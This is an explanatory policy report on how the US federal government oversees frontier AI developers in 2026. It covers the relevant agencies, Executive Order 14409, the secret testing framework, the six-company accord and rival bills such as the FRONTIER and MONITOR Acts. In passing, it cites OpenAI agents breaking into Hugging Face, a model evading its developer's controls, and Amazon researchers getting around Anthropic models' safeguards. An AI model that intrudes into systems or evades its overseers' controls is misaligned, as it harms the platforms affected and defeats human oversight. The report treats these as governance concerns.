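# Whether the United States government can govern frontier AI development through existing institutions

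## What governing frontier AI would require and which federal bodies exist

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The United States has no federal agency dedicated to overseeing these companies. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026), a brief from the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how federal officials instead rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, guidance from the White House and the terms on which the government buys software. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and people disagree about whether it needs to. Some think that existing agencies, together with agreements that developers sign voluntarily, can govern frontier AI. Some want a new regulator with the power to block a model, and others do not want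 federal officials to decide which models may be released.

### From training to release

Developers train a model by running text, code and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a stolen copy works as well as the original.

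At this stage the government has two obvious ways to intervene. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and control their sale. Developers also know about large training runs well in advance and could report them. Testing is less useful this early because even the people training a model do not fully know what the finished version will be able to do.

The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, which may begin long before the public hears of it. This stage matters more than it used to. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's own code, up from low single digits a year earlier. By the time a rule that applies only at release takes effect, the model may have helped build its successor, and a thief may have had months to copy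 it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

Developers usually release a model in steps. A developer may first let a few outside partners try the model, then offer it to customers through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on servers it controls. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before those first partners get it. The developer can also ask, while the model is still in development, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities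 pass a threshold applied by the National Security Agency.

If a model's weights stay on the developer's servers after release, the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, so the government has someone it can direct an order to. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy, and no order will recover the copies.

### The five oversight tasks

Much of the disagreement about whether existing institutions can govern frontier AI comes from people using different standards for "governing". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a demanding standard, under which the government tracks and licenses both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of models, and also licenses the models' spread. Licensing means that an activity is forbidden until the government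 approves it. The survey's short answer to whether existing law meets that standard was "no". But the standard assumes that governing requires licensing, so someone who thinks licensing is a mistake has no reason to accept it.

A more neutral yardstick is a list of jobs that somebody would have to do, whatever legal tool they used. There are five:

- Knowing what is being built. Example: a developer tells the Commerce Department that it is about to start a very large training run.
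- Testing it. Example: government specialists measure how well a new model can break into computer networks.
- Being able to stop or restrict it. Example: an official orders a developer to cut off some or all users of a released model.
- Keeping it secure. Example: a developer has to guard its model weights well enough that a foreign intelligence service cannot copy them.
- Investigating incidents. Example: after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, someone with access to the records establishes what they did and why.

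These tasks depend on one another, so an arrangement can do well on one and still be bad overall. Officials can hardly test a model they have not heard of, and if they cannot test it, they have poor grounds for stopping it. In July 2026, Bailey complained that the government had begun to restrict models without a reliable way to measure their risk or an agreed process for acting on the results.

### How federal power works

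Congress creates federal agencies and assigns their duties by statute. An agency can do only what a statute allows, so it has no general authority to act for the public good.

An agency that wants to bind a whole industry normally writes a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the usual process is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments from anyone, and considers them before issuing the final rule. The Congressional Research Service calls this the default for all agencies unless an agency's own statute sets a different procedure. The process often takes a year or more. A frontier developer can release several models in that time, so a rule that names particular capabilities may be out of date when it takes effect.

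People and companies harmed by an agency's rule or order can usually challenge it in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, judges can ask whether the statute gives the agency the authority it used, whether its decision is reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the required procedure.

Agencies now find it harder to win on the first of these points. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that courts are now the final arbiters of what a statute means. Congress can still explicitly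 grant an agency discretion, and judges must then respect the grant. The change is a problem for AI policy because the statutes are old. The drafters of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence, did not have model weights in mind, and an agency that applies such a law to a frontier developer can no longer count on courts to accept its reading just because it is reasonable.

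A president can act quickly by signing an executive order. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes an executive order as a numbered document that instructs executive branch officials to take or stop an action and cites the authority on which it rests. An order creates no new statutory power, but it can direct an agency to use powers the agency already has, or it can use powers that Congress gave directly to the president. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used presidential powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Executive orders are easy to undo, and President Trump revoked that one in January 2025.

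Executive Order 14409 shows these limits. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and with the money Congress has appropriated, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, because the order separately preserves any authority that a statute gives an agency. An agency that can already require a licence under another law keeps that power.

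### The federal bodies

Two of the relevant federal bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Federal Trade Commission, routinely enforce law against private companies. The others mostly test, buy, do research or defend the government's own systems, and their power over a developer depends largely on whether the developer consents or wants government business.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology to keep goods with military uses from adversaries. It can require a licence for an export, and Bullock and colleagues point out that its regulations cover some software and data as well as physical goods. BIS also surveys defence-related industries under the DPA. As of 2024, its most recent assessment of the American AI sector dated from 1994.

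Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition, and later added consumer protection to its mandate. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include a developer's false claims about safety testing, and it can conduct studies of an industry. Bullock and colleagues thought the commission might use these powers to track what developers were doing, but was unlikely to use them to license models.

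The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, began in 1901 as a national laboratory for weights and measures. It writes standards that companies adopt by choice. It also houses the government's civilian body for testing AI models, which has had three names in three years. That body started as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page.

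The center's latest name follows the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Researchers generally reserve "super intelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the government uses it for all AI. The center's powers did not expand when its name changed. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

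The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for classified testing. Established in 1952, it intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director determines which models count as covered frontier models. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of that assessment and that the government need not tell them the result. The NSA can assess any model already on the market, but the order gives it no way to obtain an unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

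The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2018. It defends civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, defend theirs. Its binding operational directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so frontier developers don't have to follow them. An executive order also gave CISA a role in an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 2 July 2026 to set it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and companies join voluntarily.

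The Defense Department, which recent executive orders call the Department of War, exists to fight wars and has no mandate to regulate civilian software. As a customer, however, it can write conditions into its contracts with AI developers, and in January 2026 it launched a strategy to bring more advanced AI into military operations. It can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude that supplier on security grounds.

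The Energy Department's national laboratories, which grew out of the project that built the atomic bomb, have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and staff with clearance to know how nuclear weapons work. Judging whether a model's answers about such weapons are dangerous requires that knowledge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the president's November 2025 order for the department to link its computers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. This programme gives the laboratories no authority over commercial developers.

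Two offices set AI purchasing terms for much of the rest of the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, writes memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. It issued two in April 2025 and another that December, which added transparency requirements for the language models agencies buy. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for other agencies and has given them access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government is now a large user of AI. Agencies had reported 3,611 AI uses by April 2026, of which 445 counted as high-impact, according to Felt and Pan.

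### From October 2023 to December 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan (ExecutiveGov, 2025), which came out that July. An order directed at state AI laws followed in December 2025. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and within weeks the administration had used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. By August a bill called the FRONTIER Act was before Congress. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one member wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework the same month but had not published it when CBS News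 ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. On 29 September six companies signed the non-binding "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, with 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight in the coming year. As of early December 2026, the task force's report was due in about two months.

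## The case for relying on existing agencies and agreements with developers

The Trump administration holds that existing agencies can deal with frontier AI as long as developers cooperate with them. Some people outside the administration also want Congress to hold off on heavy regulation. They expect that the government will have to regulate frontier AI eventually, but they think it would do so badly now.

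### Why rely on what exists

The government already employs people who know how attackers break into computer networks and how foreign intelligence services steal secrets. A new regulator would have to compete with the NSA for them or borrow them. As Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, no frontier developer has decades of experience with anything as complex as the government's system of secrecy classifications and security clearances. Agencies also have intelligence on the aims of foreign governments, which they can share with developers. All of this helps with guarding model weights and testing whether a model can hack. It helps less with dangers that are new to everyone, such as a model that evades its developer's controls, about which developers' staff probably know more than any agency.

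Agreements can also change quickly, whereas legislators must pass another bill to change a number in a statute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best systems then available. Congress, which enacted only 27 bills in 2023, would have struggled to keep up. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition as needed. A voluntary agreement is even more flexible, because the parties can change it whenever they like. Between June and December 2026, the administration issued an order on frontier models, finished a testing framework, signed an accord with six companies and set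 dates for carrying it out. An agency often needs longer than that to write a single rule through notice and comment.

A bad statute can last a long time. Once companies have organised themselves around a rule, changing it is disruptive, and Congress may not have the votes to try. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has held up better. Two cases don't settle whether Congress should wait to regulate a new technology. Winter and Bullock concede that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, but they argue that detailed rules for those weapons would have been foolish before anyone was building them. How far this argument applies to AI depends on whether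 developers already have dangerous systems on their servers or have yet to build them.

The administration's argument puts more weight on competition. The purpose section of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On 21 May, Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. When he signed the final order in June, the White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). In September, the vice president again praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

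Unlike Winter and Bullock's argument, the administration's gives no reason to prepare for regulation later. If regulation would make the United States lose its lead this year, it would presumably do so next year too.

### Building capacity first

Under the strategy Winter and Bullock call radical optionality, the government would avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to become good at regulating, in case it has to. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody can predict its capabilities and risks in any detail. They also assume that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. The last assumption separates them from people who would wait and see, because an agency that starts hiring when the danger is obvious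 will be ready too late.

The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They argue that governments should spend almost any amount of money and effort on a measure, as long as it doesn't slow innovation. They think the stakes justify a programme even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

Most of the proposals concern information and staff. Developers would report to a federal agency on their most capable models. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which by the essay's estimate would have required about five companies to each send the Bureau of Industry and Security one email every few months. Companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. Outside auditors would later check whether developers follow their own safety policies. Employees could tell the government about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if their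 employer had broken no law, as railway workers already can. The government would hire more experts than its current duties require and write security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it had decided what should replace them.

Radical optionality therefore supports only part of the administration's position. It is an argument against strict rules now, but several of its proposals need Congress to act soon. Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass a whistleblower law and to put the Commerce Department's model-testing center into statute with a larger mandate and more money. They also have little faith in purely voluntary standards when national security is at risk. A group of companies may write better safety standards than the government could, but it cannot force a member to follow them. Winter and Bullock call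 it "a recipe for disaster" to trust every company to comply when billions of dollars are at stake.

One objection to the strategy is that a government with more capacity to regulate will use it too early, or against its enemies. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because, in their view, the Defense Department had abused such powers in its contract dispute with Anthropic. They also argue that better testing and reporting give officials far less opportunity for abuse than emergency powers do, and that Congress can supervise the agencies.

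Timing is a harder problem for them. An agency can act only under a statute, however skilled its staff, so if Congress is as slow as the essay claims, the authority to regulate may arrive long after it is needed. One answer is the "if-then" rules the essay recommends. Congress could pass a rule now that takes effect only when a trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a stated capability. But Congress would have to write the trigger into law in advance, which requires the kind of prediction Winter and Bullock think governments make badly.

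### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a set of tests and a procedure for using them.

The tests make up the order's classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring different models, and these tasks measure advanced cyber capabilities. The officials also set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST significant. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the scheme.

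For a covered model, a developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer ten. But the government gets access before the partners, and the partners get it before the public, so agencies may have a model for well over a month before its public release.

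The government has to protect what it receives, under terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service noted that a federal system containing details of unreleased models would attract attackers.

Under the order, developers then "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners, which leaves open who decides if they disagree.

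The order ends this part by disclaiming mandatory licensing, and it sets no consequence for a bad test result. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, officials could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but they would need another law to force a delay. Of the five oversight tasks, the order helps the government with two, knowing about models and testing them, and only if their developers agree. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if a major developer declines, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

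### From the June order to the August framework

The government began to influence releases before the framework existed. In June, OpenAI announced that it would limit new models to trusted partners at the government's request. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had made this request for GPT-5.6.

Until then, developers had chosen their own early partners. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could secure their software, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got access to the latest models. One said that future releases of this kind would need the government's explicit approval of the partners. Another said that "Gold Eagle", the clearinghouse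 for software flaws that the administration launched that week, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. If these accounts are right, the practice went further than the order, which mentions only collaboration.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that companies take part in testing and meetings voluntarily and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This accurately describes the order, and OpenAI could have refused the request without breaching it. But in June the administration had used export law to temporarily block two Anthropic models, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might harm the company, even though the order allowed it to refuse.

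Some criticism came from the administration's own side. Responding to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had largely caught up with the best American ones, former White House AI czar David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He added that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

The administration finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. A selected group of technology companies got a preview, but Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the group mostly left out smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. In September more than 25 organisations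 from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the document.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

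### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If later rules use that definition, it will help determine which systems they cover.

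Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to a separate accord signed the same day, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among them. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* described four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that monitors them, independent audits, and supervision by the board. Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026) summarised a clause under which the board sets up an independent committee to oversee the internal teams and the auditors and receive their reports. This resembles how public companies handle their financial accounts, except that no law requires it.

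Press accounts describe the accord as "morally binding", meaning that it is not legally binding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. That possibility strengthens the case for starting with agreements. If officials can watch six companies try out audits for a year, Congress will have evidence to use when it decides which kinds of audit to require.

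The accord had no dates at first. The job of adding them fell to the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. On 3 December its leaders met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out what each company has committed to do:

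| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own staff group to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt baseline standards of its own for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

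The timetable requires companies to hire an auditor by the end of the year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different standards.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). It would still risk bad publicity and the displeasure of an administration that is also a large customer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements, so a company that falsely told the public it had met a deadline might be in more trouble than one that openly admitted to being late.

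Hiring an auditor also does little unless the auditor is competent and independent. A professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor, with no outside standard for the work, has little reason to pick a strict one. Londoño was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

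### The charge of licensing without published rules

Conner's article describes the administration's arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, but it gives developers fewer protections than a statutory one normally would. Applicants for a statutory licence can normally read the criteria, find out how long the agency has to decide, and challenge a refusal in court. Under the present arrangement, the criteria are classified, only some companies have seen the framework, and the order creates no enforceable rights. When a developer gives in to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

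Ropes & Gray had anticipated much of this in June, when it warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. The firm also expected the voluntary terms to become less optional over time, so that a company that stayed out could face informal pressure. Londoño, who otherwise welcomed the order, told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government might use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

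Defenders can give good reasons for keeping the tests secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which hacking skills the NSA worries about, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the framework. The order requires a classified benchmarking process, but it doesn't require secrecy about the procedure for developers, which is what the 25 organisations asked to see. The administration could publish the time limits, the criteria for choosing partners and the way to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

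Defenders can also reply that developers may refuse a request under the order, which they could not do under a licensing law. This is a real difference, but the argument would be more convincing if a large developer had refused a request, released its model and faced no consequences.

The complaint about incumbents concerns both developers and their customers. Large developers have seen the framework and can plan around it, while most small ones have to guess what it says. A bank that is a trusted partner can use a new model to repair its systems weeks before a rival bank can. Ropes & Gray thought this might create a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first.

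The reply to concerns about customers is fairly strong. Anthropic was already giving Mythos only to organisations it had picked, and it added another 150 in June, so the government did not create the tiers of access. Some staging of access is hard to avoid if defenders are to get a dangerous model before attackers do. Government involvement could even make the selection fairer if the government published how it chooses.

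Defenders can point out that the threshold depends on capability, so a small company with a weaker model has nothing to submit. A licensing law might be harder on small companies, since lawyers and paperwork would take a larger share of their budgets. But these points concern cost, and the excluded developers' main problem is a lack of information. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs to know the terms more than OpenAI does, because it cannot withdraw the model if the government later objects.

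Publishing the framework would address much of the criticism, and the president could order it without Congress. But publication would not help if a developer declined to take part, because neither the order nor the accord gives the government the power to compel participation.

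## The case for a new regulator with power to block models

Supporters of a new regulator want Congress to make testing compulsory for frontier developers, and most want an official to have the power to stop a dangerous model. They would still use the experts the government already employs, but under a law written to regulate frontier AI.

### Why voluntary agreements and old laws fall short

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) bases its case for a new agency on a recent episode in which the government stopped two models without a law giving a regulator power to block them. In June 2026, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it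 needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days.

Rasser argues that officials had no agreed way to check Amazon's finding and no remedy smaller than a shutdown, though he leaves open whether they were right about the danger. He wants a law that matches the remedy to the danger. For a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards, the developer might only have to patch it and watch for misuse. For a model that gives attackers moderate help, the developer might have to limit access and keep better logs. Officials would save emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

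Supporters also want to replace voluntary agreements. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. That month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies but thought only legislation could make every company accept them. Developers with something to hide have more reason to refuse a monitor, so a voluntary scheme may miss the companies that most need watching.

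Some developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, argues that elected governments, not companies alone, must ultimately set the rules. It recommends that Congress make CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, permanent and fund it properly. An executive order cannot bind the next president to do either.

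Rasser adds that building a good tester and giving it legal power are separate jobs, and that Congress has to do both. If officials can test models but have no power to act on the results, they will use poorly suited laws, such as export controls. Legal power without a credible tester will lead them to issue orders based on claims that nobody has checked. Courts may also insist on a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance.

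The June episode suggests that officials will block models when they are alarmed enough, regardless of any executive order on licensing. If so, the government already has the power to block models and lacks only rules for using it. But a new statute would leave the old ones in force, so a Commerce secretary who found the new procedure slow could go back to export law unless Congress made that procedure the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds.

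### From licensing proposals to the FRONTIER Act

The idea is older than the events of 2026 and once had more support from industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's study of frontier AI laws, says that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It called for an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models and audit license applicants.

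A narrower Senate bill, introduced in late 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and the cloud services that rent out computing power. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying them, with steep penalties for those that did not, as MeriTalk reported. None of these proposals became law.

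The current round of bills began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join him.

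Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the bill would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but CAISI's standards would have stayed voluntary. Large developers would have had to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report serious safety incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the threshold for a large developer was more than $500 million in gross revenue.

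The draft gave no regulator the power to block a model. It relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies approved to check developers' models and safety practices. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop a product that one of these organisations found too dangerous to release. In return for the duties the bill placed on them, developers would have gained three years without state laws on how they develop models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the bill did too little to justify this. He thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaced.

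In July the sponsors took out the parts on frontier AI and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license the verification organisations. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one its developer used only internally. Preemption became narrower and covered new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the audits and the narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers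 to report violations.

Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the July version as pending in a House committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities. They will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His administration's position may be less fixed than the June order suggests. Rasser notes that Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said in May that the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to drug approval.

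### The five live proposals

Two more bills appeared in early December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the two with Trahan's revised bill. The table adds OpenAI's blueprint and a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and Politico published in October.

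| Proposal | Who tests models | Approval needed before release? | Who sets safety standards | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Licensed private verifiers | No | No binding federal standards for models | Emergency order from the Commerce Department | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | No general licence, but models must meet the standards | The government | The Commerce secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order | Stay in force |
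| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verifiers | Yes | The government, through its approval decisions | It withholds approval | Stay in force |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | No, but CAISI must have had time to test | CAISI sets standards for assessments | No power to block | Overridden |
| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators that register with Commerce | No | Nobody in the federal government | Commerce asks a federal court for an order | Overridden |

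The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing proposals of 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing voluntary review. Under the Act, however, a developer would have to settle any dispute with officials before releasing a covered model.

OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory but give CAISI no power to block a release. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, and developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could publish that finding and release the model anyway. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits might well deter it, but the decision would be the company's. A developer could also release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology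 (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases.

#### Government testers or private ones

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers instead. Under the July version of FRONTIER, which the Foundation for American Innovation supported, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. An outside auditor would check that a large developer was following its own plan, but that check alone would not show whether the plan was adequate.

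The Foundation for American Innovation argues that private specialists have more capacity and expertise than the government, and that competition gives them a reason to improve. The Washington Examiner article argues that the government should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Presumably the hope is that several organisations will invent good tests sooner than a single agency would.

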